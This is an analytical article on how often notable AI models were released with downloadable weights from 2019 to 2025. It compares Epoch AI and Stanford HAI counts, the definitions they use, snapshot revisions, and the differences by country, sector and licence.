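# The share of open-weight releases among notable AI models, 2019 to 2025

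## How Epoch AI counts notable models and records access to their weights

The weights of an AI model, also called its parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, so anyone who has them can run the model and modify it. Some developers put the weights online for anyone to download. Others keep them private and answer users' queries from their own servers, and some never release the model to the public.

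Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI development, keeps a public database of models and records what access the developer gives to the weights of most of them. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) uses that database for the model release figures in its yearly statistical report, the AI Index. Both sources let readers calculate an open-weight share, which is the number of models whose weights the public can download divided by the total number of models in the same dataset and year. Most of the disagreement between published figures comes from differences in which models people include in each count.

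### What an open-weight release includes

A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, under any licence. Open-source software traditionally comes with everything needed to rebuild it, but AI developers often release much less. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), 60.7% of the notable models of 2024 had no published training code. Anyone may run and adapt Nvidia's language model Nemotron-4 340B, for example, but outsiders cannot repeat its training. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's records from about March 2025, labels the model's weights "open weights (unrestricted)" and lists its training code and training data as unreleased.

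An application programming interface (API) lets a program send queries to the developer's servers and receive the model's answers. The developer keeps the weights and can change the model or switch it off.

Epoch AI's labels cover only a model's release, and people may be unable to use a model even if they can download it. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on generative AI, separates release from access, which it defines as the practical ability to use what a developer has released. One requirement it lists for access is the computing infrastructure to run the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion weights, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory.

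### Which models count

Of the 3,731 models in the database, Epoch AI marks 1,128 as notable. This is the subset that Epoch AI recommends for data analysis, and the one behind the AI Index figures. Every entry in the database needs reliable documentation, a component that learns and an actual training run, which keeps out purely theoretical proposals. Under the criteria of June 2026, Epoch AI then flags a model as notable if it has any of the following:

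- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance on a par with these
- comparable notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

Several of the notability criteria leave room for discretion. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, has ten submissions from at least three research groups, or was published in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch's staff may also accept other evidence. They counted the weather model GraphCast as state of the art because it did well against other weather models, although there was no standalone benchmark. The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model so far. If that model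 cost $500 million, a new one must cost at least $5 million to qualify on cost alone.

The criteria have also changed. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, which includes edits up to February 2024, set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no cost test. As late as November 2026, Epoch AI's FAQ for the data still gave 1,000, while its documentation gave 5,000. The documentation is more detailed, and some of the revisions to past years fit the 5,000 threshold better.

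When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI prefers the version with the most training compute and adds the others only if they are notable in their own right. This probably lowers the open-weight share a little, because a developer that releases the weights of its small models but sells access to the largest may have only the largest counted.

Epoch AI also maintains a set of large-scale models, defined only by training compute above 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations in training). That is roughly the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Rahman, Owen and You introduced the set in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024), partly because American and European rules had begun to use compute thresholds. They estimated that such a training run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so a model just over the threshold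 can fail the cost test for notability.

The two sets therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. Epoch AI counts a large-scale model as notable only if it also meets the notability criteria (*Large-Scale AI Models*, 2024). Many notable models fall below the large-scale threshold of 10^23 FLOP. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, appears in the AI Index's charts of notable models, but no model passed the threshold until DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Epoch AI lists 521 models that passed it or may have done so, which leaves at least 607 of the 1,128 notable models outside the large-scale set. The open-weight share of one set cannot be used as the share of the other, particularly because counts of confirmed large-scale models omit those whose developers disclose too little for a compute estimate.

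### The access labels, and the count for 2024

Epoch AI has three access labels for models with downloadable weights, which differ by licence, and three for closed models. The AI Index adds a group for models whose status is unclear. The table gives Stanford HAI's examples and its count of notable models for 2024. AlphaGeometry solves geometry problems and ESM3 98B models proteins. The other examples are general-purpose models.

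| Label | What the public gets | Example | Models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights (unrestricted) | The weights, free to use, modify and redistribute | AlphaGeometry | 7 |
| Open weights (restricted use) | The weights, with conditions on their use | DeepSeek-V3 | 11 |
| Open weights (noncommercial) | The weights, for research or other noncommercial use | Mistral Large 2 | 6 |
| API access | Answers to queries, which programs can send | o1 | 20 |
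| Hosted access (no API) | Use through the developer's website or app | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 |
| Unreleased | No access | ESM3 98B | 10 |
| Unknown | Unclear or undisclosed | none given | 2 |

In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI gave a ban on commercial use as an example of a "restricted use" condition, which would leave the "noncommercial" group with little purpose. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) separates the two more clearly, defining "noncommercial" as limited to research and "restricted use" as permitting broader use with some conditions. The entries in *Compute-intensive models* fit the 2026 definitions. Llama 3.1-405B is "restricted use" because its licence has acceptable-use rules and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission. Mistral Large 2 is "noncommercial" because its licence covers only research and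 noncommercial use, and businesses need a separate licence to run it commercially on their own machines.

All three groups are open-weight, since the public can download the weights. For 2024 they contain 7, 11 and 6 models, a total of 24 of 61 (39%).

That denominator includes ten models that only the developer and its chosen partners could use, and two whose status was unclear. Without them the share is 24 of 49, or 49%. Both figures are correct. The first is the share of all notable models that the public could download. The second is the share among models that the public could use in some known way, which suits a comparison between downloads and paid services. Counting only models with unrestricted licences as open gives 7 of 61, or 11%. Using the first basis for one year and the second for the next can show a rise of ten percentage points even if developers' release practices have not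 changed.

The large-scale dataset at first used a simpler distinction between downloadable models and the rest. Rahman and colleagues counted a model as downloadable if it was fully open-source or if its weights were released under "permissive or open-source licenses". It is unclear from that wording whether a model with a research-only licence counts as downloadable.

### Countries and sectors

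Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where any of its paper's authors belongs to a university, company or other institution, so a paper with authors in Beijing and Boston adds one model to both the Chinese and American counts. Epoch AI records the country of the developing organisation, which can have several. For instance, Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra has the tags "United States", "United Kingdom" and "Multinational" in *Compute-intensive models*. Rahman and colleagues avoided double counting by putting cross-border collaborations in a separate multinational group.

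The AI Index's charts show the effect of counting a joint model once for each country involved. For 2024, the country bars in the 2025 edition add up to 62, although there were 61 models. For 2025, the bars in Stanford HAI's later text of the 2026 edition add up to 107 for 102 models. The charts show only selected countries, so a sum can also fall below the total. Comparing American and Chinese open-weight shares requires dividing each country's open-weight models by that country's own total, with joint American-Chinese models counted in both.

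Epoch AI labels a model "industry" or "academia" by where its authors work, and calls it a collaboration when at least 30% of them come from each sector. If eight of a paper's ten authors work for a company and two for a university, the model does not count as a collaboration, and the sector figures omit the university. The AI Index also has groups for government institutes, such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and for nonprofit research collectives, such as the Allen Institute for AI.

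For 2024, Stanford HAI counted 55 notable models from industry, five from industry and academia jointly, one from industry and government jointly, and none from academia alone. MIT and UC Berkeley still have two models each in the same edition's tally by organisation, evidently through joint work. Stanford HAI cautions that the zero means only that Epoch AI had not identified any academic model as notable, and that academic papers can take years to gain recognition. A threshold of 5,000 citations lengthens that wait, so the figures for universities are least reliable in the most recent years.

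### Why figures from different editions do not join up

Epoch AI updates the downloadable database file every day (*Data on AI Models*, 2025), whereas each version of the AI Index uses a snapshot, a copy from a single date. The 2025 edition uses a snapshot from 17 March 2025. The 2026 edition has two versions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a snapshot from 12 February 2026, and the later version uses one from 22 April. The totals below come from their charts of notable models by access type.

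| Year of release | Snapshot of March 2025 | Snapshot of February 2026 | Snapshot of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 72 | 68 | 68 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 | 50 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 | 78 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | 95 | 102 |

The total for 2024 grew by 37 models, or 61%, between the two editions. Much of this growth came from the usual delay in adding models. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months, so the latest year in any snapshot is the least complete.

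Delay cannot explain why the totals for some earlier years fell. The 2018 total fell the most, from 51 to 37. The higher citation threshold is a likely cause, since it would remove the notable flag from older papers that have between 1,000 and 5,000 citations and meet no other notability criterion. This is a guess, because Epoch AI's changelog, which has entries up to July 2025, does not mention the new threshold.

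Country counts changed just as quickly. The February snapshot listed 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, and IEEE Spectrum reported these figures in April 2026. The April snapshot listed 59 and 35, and Stanford HAI's web summary of the chapter, *Research and Development* (2026), uses these later figures. In the ten weeks between the snapshots, the total for 2025 rose from 95 to 102, while the total for 2024 stayed at 98. Based on the February totals, Stanford HAI wrote that fewer notable models had appeared in 2025 than in 2024, and it left that sentence in place after the April totals showed an increase.

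The Next Web (2026) combined counts from two editions when it reported that China's count had "doubled from 15 the previous year" to 30. The 15 matches the 2025 edition's count for 2024, and the 30 is the 2026 edition's first count for 2025. Stanford HAI, which used one snapshot for both years, found that the number of new models had declined in every major region.

The same mistake can affect open-weight shares, because models added late may differ from those already listed. Late additions are more often less prominent models, and Stanford HAI cautions that Epoch AI may overlook releases from countries that receive less coverage. Suppose the original 61 models of 2024 all stayed in the dataset with the same labels. If none of the 37 additions had open weights, the share for 2024 would drop from 39% to 24%; if all of them did, it would rise to 62%. Comparing the old 39% with a 2025 share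 from the next edition would mix this revision with any real change in what developers released. All years in a series have to come from one snapshot, and even then the last year is provisional.

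## 2019 to 2023: from research releases to commercial APIs

OpenAI eventually published the weights of GPT-2, its 2019 language model. It withheld the weights of its 2020 model, GPT-3, and offered access through an API instead. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls OpenAI the canonical example of a developer that changes its release terms from one model to the next.

Developers kept weights private partly for commercial reasons. TIME reported in 2024 that selling access is central to the business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a customer who can download a model has less reason to pay for queries. Controlling access also lets a developer restrict harmful uses. Meta, by contrast, earned its money elsewhere, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

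Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. According to Rahman and colleagues, this was the first downloadable model trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3. Models of GPT-3's scale had therefore existed for almost two years before the public could download one. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and two months later Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-180B. Falcon-180B took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than any earlier downloadable model but about a fifth as much as GPT-4.

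### More API access, and less training code

API-only releases of notable models have increased steadily since 2020, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. The index charts the number of models in each access group but does not give a combined yearly share for the three open-weight groups.

API access can grow without the open-weight share falling. A company that once described a model in a paper and kept it in-house may now sell access to it, which replaces one kind of closed model with another. In a hypothetical year with 100 notable models, 40 are open-weight, 10 are available through an API and 50 are unreleased. If developers had offered 30 of the unreleased models through an API, the number of API models would have risen from 10 to 40, and the open-weight share would still be 40%.

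In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased training code. By 2023, developers were withholding the training code for most notable models, so a typical open-weight release probably gave outside researchers less than it had in 2020.

### Universities and companies

The open-weight share can change even if every developer keeps the same release policy. If universities publish weights more often than companies do, the share falls as companies produce more of the models. Suppose universities publish the weights of 60% of their notable models and companies 30%. The overall share is 39% when universities make 30% of the models, and about 32% when they make 5%.

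Companies came to dominate the development of notable AI models, and Stanford HAI found that their share grew steadily over the decade to 2025. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) attributes 51 of the notable models of 2023 to industry and 15 to academia, not counting joint work, though academia's count may still rise. From 2014 to 2025, Google produced 193 notable models, while Tsinghua and Stanford, the most productive universities, produced 26 each.

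Cost is a large part of the explanation. The original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design underlies most later language models, took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP to train. Stanford HAI gives about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, about seven million times as much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Stanford HAI concluded that costs on this scale had effectively excluded universities from developing leading models.

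It is less clear how much this shift affected the open-weight share. There appears to be no published table of notable models by lab type, access and year. Epoch AI's file records all three for each model, so researchers could make one.

The closest published evidence is in *70 Years of AI*, Malik's personal analysis of Epoch AI's data. It uses logistic regression to estimate how strongly each of several factors predicts whether a model has open weights. Having an industry developer was the strongest predictor of closed weights, ahead of the model's size, training compute and field of use. Academic developers were significantly more likely to publish weights.

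This supports the idea that academic models were more often downloadable, but it does not give a rate for notable models. Malik pooled 3,305 models from many years, and only 981 of them were notable. Academic models that become notable may differ from the average university release.

Malik also found that the open-weight share of all models rose sharply in 2023, and attributed this to Llama 2, the French company Mistral's models and the many models that developers built on them. Malik does not test that explanation, but the database contains 55 models derived from the Llama 2 family and 14 from Mistral 7B. Such derivatives can raise the open-weight share of all models. A count of notable models would probably exclude most of them, so a popular release would raise the open-weight share of notable models much less.

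### Epoch AI's large-scale models in April 2024

The first version of Epoch AI's large-scale dataset, which Rahman and colleagues published in April 2024, contained 81 models. All but seven were language models or models that handled both text and images. The public could download the weights of 38 of the 81.

| Developers | Large-scale models | Downloadable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese organisations | 19 | 12 | 63% |
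| All others | 62 | 26 | 42% |
| Total | 81 | 38 | 47% |

Of the other 62 models, 43 came from the United States, six from the United Kingdom, ten from other single countries and three from multinational collaborations.

Chinese developers were already more likely than others to publish weights at this scale. They included large companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, start-ups such as DeepSeek and Baichuan, and Tsinghua University. All 12 downloadable Chinese models were language models trained on English and Chinese text. But the numbers are small. If developers had kept the weights of three of these models private, the share of Chinese models with downloadable weights would have been 47%, not far above the 42% elsewhere.

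One company, Meta, also had a large effect on the total. It had released 12 downloadable models at this scale, as many as all the Chinese organisations together. Among the other 69 models in the dataset, the open-weight share is 38%. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how a typical developer behaved.

The dataset includes too few models made by academia alone to compare them with industry's. Industry alone made 71 of the models and academia alone made two. Another six came from industry and academia jointly, and two from government institutions.

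Rahman and colleagues found that 86% of the downloadable models were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. About five used more, and the largest, Falcon-180B, used less than 10^25 FLOP, a level that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both exceeded. The open-weight share was therefore 47% among models above 10^23 FLOP and zero among those above 10^25.

The 47% also combines years with very different release practices. None of the large-scale models released before OPT-175B in May 2022 was downloadable. There were at least five of them: AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero, Google's chatbot Meena, GPT-3 and the language model Jurassic-1. Without these five, the share is half (38 of 76), and excluding any other models from before May 2022 would raise it further. So at this scale, downloadable models became more common while API-only releases were increasing among notable models.

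The published totals are too inconsistent for a precise yearly series. Rahman and colleagues give the number of large-scale models in 2020 as both 2 and 11, and Epoch AI later gave 5. Most of the 81 large-scale models date from 2022 (21 models) and 2023 (42 models).

### Was it really "almost half"?

Rahman and colleagues summarised their result as "almost half". Cottier, You and Martemianova (2024) repeated the description that June in *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights*, a short Epoch AI data summary. They reported 84 downloadable models with known compute but did not give the total number of models.

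For 84 to be slightly less than half, the dataset would need at least 169 models with known compute. In October 2024, Epoch AI counted only 127, plus 94 that probably exceeded the threshold but had no confirmed estimate. Epoch AI did in one place describe all 221 as having known compute, but neither total fits, because 84 is 66% of 127 and 38% of 221.

One possible explanation is that Epoch AI updated the number of downloadable models after June without changing the headline. The October version of its dataset page shows the number as 0, evidently a display error, which suggests that software fills it in automatically. The April count of 38 out of 81 is the only one of these figures that clearly supports the headline.

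Even that count leaves out models without a compute estimate. Rahman and colleagues listed 86 such candidates separately. They started with models from 2022 or later whose compute was unknown, then excluded those with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion training data points and those made by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model. Finally, they inspected the rest and dropped those that had probably used less than 10^23 FLOP, judging by evidence such as their hardware or abilities.

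Adding all 86 to the original 81 gives 167 models. The open-weight share would be 23% (38 of 167) if none of the 86 was downloadable and 74% (124 of 167) if all of them were. Removing any candidates that turn out to be below the threshold would only narrow this range toward the original 47%.

The true share was probably below 47%. Epoch AI usually estimates compute from a model's size and the amount of training data, or from the hardware and the length of training. Anyone who downloads a model can find its size by counting its parameters, but a company that only sells access can keep all of these figures private. Closed models are therefore more likely to be missing from the main dataset. Possible omissions included well-known models such as Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora.

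Rahman and colleagues did not report how many of the 86 candidates were downloadable. The share would stay at 47% if about 40 were, but fall to 35% if only 20 were. Some of the candidates may well have been downloadable, because Alibaba, which published weights for its Qwen models, had more models in the combined list than in the confirmed one.

The search for models may also have favoured open ones. The researchers scanned Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights, for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. They also checked benchmark rankings, company announcements and news in 15 languages other than English, which would have turned up many closed models. But a search of public sources would miss models that companies never announced, which are closed by definition.

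### Why Stanford HAI found that two-thirds were open

In the same month, Stanford HAI published a much higher figure. It counted 149 foundation models (models that are trained on large, broad datasets and can be adapted to many tasks) released in 2023. Of these, 98 were open, 23 offered limited access (usually through an API), and 28 were available only to their developers. The open share is 65.8%, although Stanford HAI gave it as 65.7% in its online summary.

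| Year | Foundation models | Open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| 2022 | 72 | 32 | 44% |
| 2023 | 149 | 98 | 66% |

The number of open models released each year tripled between 2022 and 2023, while the number of closed models rose by just over a quarter, from 40 to 51.

These figures on foundation models come from Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford project that also tracks related datasets and applications. Stanford HAI used a different source, Epoch AI, for the notable models in the previous part of the chapter.

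The 66% is far above Epoch AI's 47% partly because it covers one year, whereas Epoch AI's dataset goes back to 2017 and includes the years before any model of that size was downloadable. Ecosystem Graphs also has no minimum for training compute, so it can include smaller models. In Epoch AI's data, downloadable models were most common near the bottom of the compute range, and many more probably fell below it.

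Ecosystem Graphs also tracks "child models", which developers make from existing ones, so a single open release can lead to several more entries. Academia produced 28 of the 149 models it lists for 2023, or 19%, compared with two of the 81 in Epoch AI's dataset. If universities publish weights more often, as Malik's analysis suggests, their larger presence in Ecosystem Graphs would raise its open share further. None of the published figures shows how much each difference contributes.

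Limited coverage of Chinese models is a weaker explanation. Stanford HAI warns that Ecosystem Graphs may miss models from China and South Korea, and it lists only 20 Chinese models for 2023. But 63% of the Chinese models in Epoch AI's dataset were open, so adding more Chinese models with a similar open share would hardly change an overall share of 66%.

The meaning of "open" is also unclear, so the 66% is best read as a share of models with downloadable weights, whatever their licences. Stanford HAI described the 98 models as "open-source" and said that anyone could freely use and modify them. But its example of an open model was Llama 2, and TIME reported that Meta's policy for its Llama models bans military and some other uses.

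Later descriptions applied the number to different groups of models. The introduction to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) said that two-thirds of new large language models were open-source, although the count was of foundation models, which also include other kinds. Robeco's *Many models* (2024), a note from an asset manager, then stated that 66% of "notable large models today" were open source and named both the AI Index and Epoch as sources. That wording extends a count of one year's foundation models to all current notable models. Epoch AI selects notable models by different criteria, and Stanford HAI had not reported a 66% open share for them.

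## 2024 and 2025: more API-only releases, and open weights from China

In 2025, developers offered 47 of 102 notable models (46%) only through an API, according to the later version of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. API access was also the most common arrangement in 2024, but by a smaller margin. That year, 30 of 98 models (31%) were API-only, according to the labels on Stanford HAI's chart. The share grew by about 15 percentage points in a year.

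Stanford HAI describes this as a continuing shift toward controlled access, but the least controlled type of release, open weights that anyone may use, modify and redistribute, was the second most common in 2025. Stanford HAI does not give the number of these models in its text, but it can be inferred from the two charts. Between the February and April snapshots, the API count for 2025 rose from 45 to 47, and only one other labelled group changed, from 26 to 27. Because 2025 was the only year whose total changed, 27 is almost certainly the number of unrestricted open-weight models that year. The neighbouring label suggests that there were 15 in 2024.

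| Access | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| API only | 30 (31%) | 47 (46%) |
| Open weights (unrestricted) | 15 (15%) | 27 (26%) |
| All other groups | 53 (54%) | 28 (27%) |
| Total | 98 | 102 |

API-only releases and unrestricted open weights both grew, while the other groups shrank to about half their former size. Those groups include open-weight models with restricted or noncommercial licences, and models that developers kept in-house or offered only through a website or app.

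### The change in the open-weight share

The last row of groups mixes open and closed models, so the counts above give only a range for the total open-weight share in each year. In 2025, at least 27 models (26%) and at most 55 (54%) were open-weight. The upper limit includes every model outside the API group, which is unrealistic because Stanford HAI lists hosted-only access among the remaining release types.

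The limits for 2024 depend on the 61 models that Stanford HAI counted a year earlier, 24 of them open-weight. If all 61 kept their labels, between 8 and 27 of the 37 models that Epoch AI added were open-weight, because the API group grew by 10 and the unrestricted group by 8. That gives a share of 33% to 52%. The two ranges overlap so much that the share could have risen or fallen considerably.

By a rough estimate, the total share of open-weight models hardly changed. In the first count for 2024, half of the models in the "other" groups were open-weight (17 of 34). If the same proportion applies to those groups in the revised data for both years, the total share was about 42% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. This assumption may well be wrong, particularly for 2025, but if it holds, the extra API models mostly replaced other closed ones.

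Malik's analysis of Epoch AI's whole database shows a clearer rise in the open-weight share, from 43% of models released in 2024 to 51% of those released in 2025. This increase only partly reversed a drop from 2023 to 2024. Malik attributes the longer trend toward openness mainly to mid-sized models and finds that the most advanced ones are less likely to be open, so a rise among all models is weak evidence of a rise among notable ones.

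Training code became even harder to get. Developers withheld it for 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025 and published it as open source for four. The status of the other 17 was unknown.

### Too few university models to compare

Companies produced 93 of the notable models of 2025. Another five came from companies and universities jointly, two from universities alone, and two from other kinds of organisation. Stanford HAI's first count for 2024 included none from universities alone.

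This makes a comparison by lab type almost useless. With two academic models, the only possible open-weight shares are 0%, 50% and 100%. Adding the five joint models brings the total to seven, but reclassifying one would still change the share by 14 percentage points. The count is also unstable, since Stanford HAI had found only one academic model in the February snapshot.

Industry made 90% of 2024's notable models in the first count and 91% of 2025's, so the growing dominance of companies cannot explain recent changes in the open-weight share. Any large change must have come from what companies decided to release, or from which companies made the models.

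University researchers still contributed to open-weight models, though mostly through joint work. Tsinghua University helped develop four notable models in 2025, as many as Meta or DeepSeek produced. Epoch AI credits GLM-4.6, an open-weight language model, to both Tsinghua and the Beijing company Z.ai.

### American and Chinese models

Stanford HAI counts 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean for 2025, but it does not break these totals down by access type. No published count of notable models appears to do so. The nearest substitute is to combine a list of the most productive developers with what is known about their releases.

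| Developer | Notable models, 2025 | Open-weight examples | Closed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | 20 | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5, GPT-4.5 |
| Google (US) | 14 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Anthropic (US) | 7 | – | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| xAI (US) | 5 | – | Grok 3, Grok 4 |
| Meta (US) | 4 | Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout | – |
| Alibaba (China) | 11 | Qwen3-235B-A22B, QwQ-32B | Qwen3-Max, Qwen2.5-Max |
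| DeepSeek (China) | 4 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1 | – |

The model counts come from Stanford HAI. The examples come from Epoch AI's table of models with benchmark results, which is not limited to notable models, so some examples may not be in the counts.

The list is indirect evidence, but it allows an upper limit on the open-weight share of American models. If OpenAI's only open-weight models on the list were the two gpt-oss models, and Anthropic and xAI had none, then those three companies made 30 closed models. That leaves at most 29 of the 59 American models, or 49%, that could be open-weight. The real share was probably well below that, because most of Google's best-known models were also closed.

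It is harder to set a limit for China. Epoch AI wrote that nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight, while the most advanced American ones remained closed. But it was comparing only the models that had the highest score in their country when they came out, and the 35 Chinese models on the notable list may not have followed the same pattern. Alibaba, the largest Chinese contributor, sold access to its biggest model, Qwen3-Max, and published the weights of smaller ones, so its 11 models on the list were not necessarily all open.

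By April 2024, Chinese developers had published the weights of 12 of their 19 large-scale models, a higher proportion than developers elsewhere. In 2025, the difference was stark among the top models.

As with universities and companies, the total share also depends on how many models each country contributes. Here is an invented example. American developers publish the weights of 20% of their models and Chinese developers 80%, and neither changes its habits:

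| | American models | Chinese models | Open-weight models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 40 | 12 + 32 = 44 | 44% |
| Year 2 | 80 | 20 | 16 + 16 = 32 | 32% |

The total share falls by 12 percentage points although nobody has become more secretive, and it would rise by the same amount if the years were reversed.

The actual mix of models may have shifted toward China. Epoch AI's running count of large-scale models by country implies about two new American models for each Chinese one in 2024, and about 1.7 in the first eight months of 2025. Such a shift would tend to raise the worldwide open-weight share, which may be one reason the growth of API-only releases did not clearly lower it.

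### Why Chinese developers released their weights

Releasing a model for download lets its developer reach customers it otherwise could not. A European company that would never send its data to servers in China can run Alibaba's Qwen models on its own machines. A start-up can adapt the models without asking permission. Alibaba also has a cloud computing business, so it can earn money by renting machines to customers who run models that are free to download.

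A company may hesitate to build a product on an open model whose licence comes with conditions. Chinese developers loosened their terms in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI labels Alibaba's Qwen-7B, from September 2023, and Qwen1.5-72B, from February 2024, as "restricted use". It labels Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, and the main open model of the Qwen3 series, from April 2025, as "unrestricted". DeepSeek made the same change within weeks. Its DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is labelled "restricted use", and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, is labelled "unrestricted".

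The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that the leading Chinese models had moved to MIT and Apache 2.0, standard software licences that permit commercial use, modification and redistribution with very few conditions. Stanford researchers interpreted the change as a deliberate attempt to speed up global adoption. The move was not universal, though. Epoch AI labels Kimi K2, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July 2025, as "restricted use".

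The new licences may also explain part of the growth in unrestricted releases among notable models. In Stanford HAI's first count for 2024, restricted-use models outnumbered unrestricted ones 11 to 7. In 2025, unrestricted models were the largest open-weight group. A developer that moves from a restricted licence to MIT adds to the unrestricted count without changing the open-weight share.

Competition within China probably mattered too. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, which had pursued a closed strategy, began publishing the weights of some of its main models. Once several capable models are free to download, it is difficult to charge for access to a similar one. That is an inference about Baidu's reasons, but it would also help explain why open-weight releases spread among Chinese companies with quite different businesses.

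The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) focuses more on Chinese industry. It argues that open models and China's manufacturing strength reinforce each other, because open models let factories, logistics networks and robotics companies deploy AI cheaply. This explains how the country might benefit better than it explains why a particular company gives its weights away, since most of the gains would go to other firms. The wish for wider adoption explains the companies' choices more directly.

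### Releases compared with use

A count of releases gives the same weight to a model that millions of people use and one that hardly anybody uses. Measuring use instead gives different results for the two countries and for the balance between open and closed models.

On Hugging Face, Chinese models were well ahead in 2025. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives download figures from a study by Longpre and colleagues (2025):

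| Origin of the model | Downloads, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.7 billion | 44.2% |
| United States | 1.7 billion | 27.9% |
| Individual users | 851 million | 13.9% |
| International or online groups | 439 million | 7.2% |

China had about 1.6 times as many downloads as the United States, although the United States had about 1.7 times as many notable models. Both can be true because the most productive American companies kept most of their best-known models off Hugging Face.

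The American share had been above 60% at the end of 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI models such as BERT and CLIP dominated the site. Some of the apparent fall may come from the method, because the 2025 figures count only downloads in a model's first year and so leave out older American models that people still use.

Much of the Chinese lead came from Alibaba's Qwen family. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, an analysis from the AI newsletter Interconnects, shows that Qwen was the most downloaded family, and that DeepSeek and Meta were the next most downloaded developers. Qwen was also the most popular starting point for fine-tuned models, and its share of them grew throughout 2025. The count of fine-tuned models excludes those with five downloads or fewer, so barely used models cannot explain the result.

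Open-weight models averaged about 30% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send queries to many companies' models. Download counts cannot measure this share, because closed models cannot be downloaded.

OpenRouter's figures omit closed-model use by people who use ChatGPT directly and by companies that buy access straight from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also omit models that companies run on their own machines, which are usually open-weight. The omitted closed-model use is probably larger, so the open-weight share of all AI use was probably below 30%. But OpenRouter's customers can switch between models easily, so their choices are a fair test of what developers pick when open and closed models are equally convenient.

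### Releases in 2026

Several releases in 2026 do not fit a simple division between closed American models and open Chinese ones. Meta, the largest source of downloadable models in Epoch AI's first large-scale dataset, kept the weights of its new model Muse Spark private.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing its weights, Bloomberg reported that month. Alibaba had already withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max.

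Other Chinese developers kept publishing their strongest models. In October, Epoch AI ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cybersecurity skills. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the model led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

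## How the figures were used in policy arguments, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, governments writing rules for powerful AI models had to decide whether to treat models with downloadable weights differently. Epoch AI's figures for the open-weight share played little part in those decisions. Some officials and advocates used no figures, and others relied more on download and usage figures or on the capability lag, which is the time the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

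### Compute thresholds in American and European rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. Rahman and colleagues built their large-scale dataset partly in response to these thresholds, so the dataset's open-weight share cannot have influenced them.

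The open models behind the "almost half" finding of April 2024 were all too small to reach the European or American threshold for training compute. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released that July, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, above the European threshold but below the American one.

Rahman and colleagues took the share to suggest that cutting-edge capabilities become widely available soon after closed developers achieve them, a conclusion that matters for policy. The share cannot show this, because it does not measure how capable the open models are or how long they took to catch up. It could still be 47% if every open model were five years behind the best closed ones.

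### The American review of open weights

The executive order also called for a Commerce Department report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the department, published it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report covers broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

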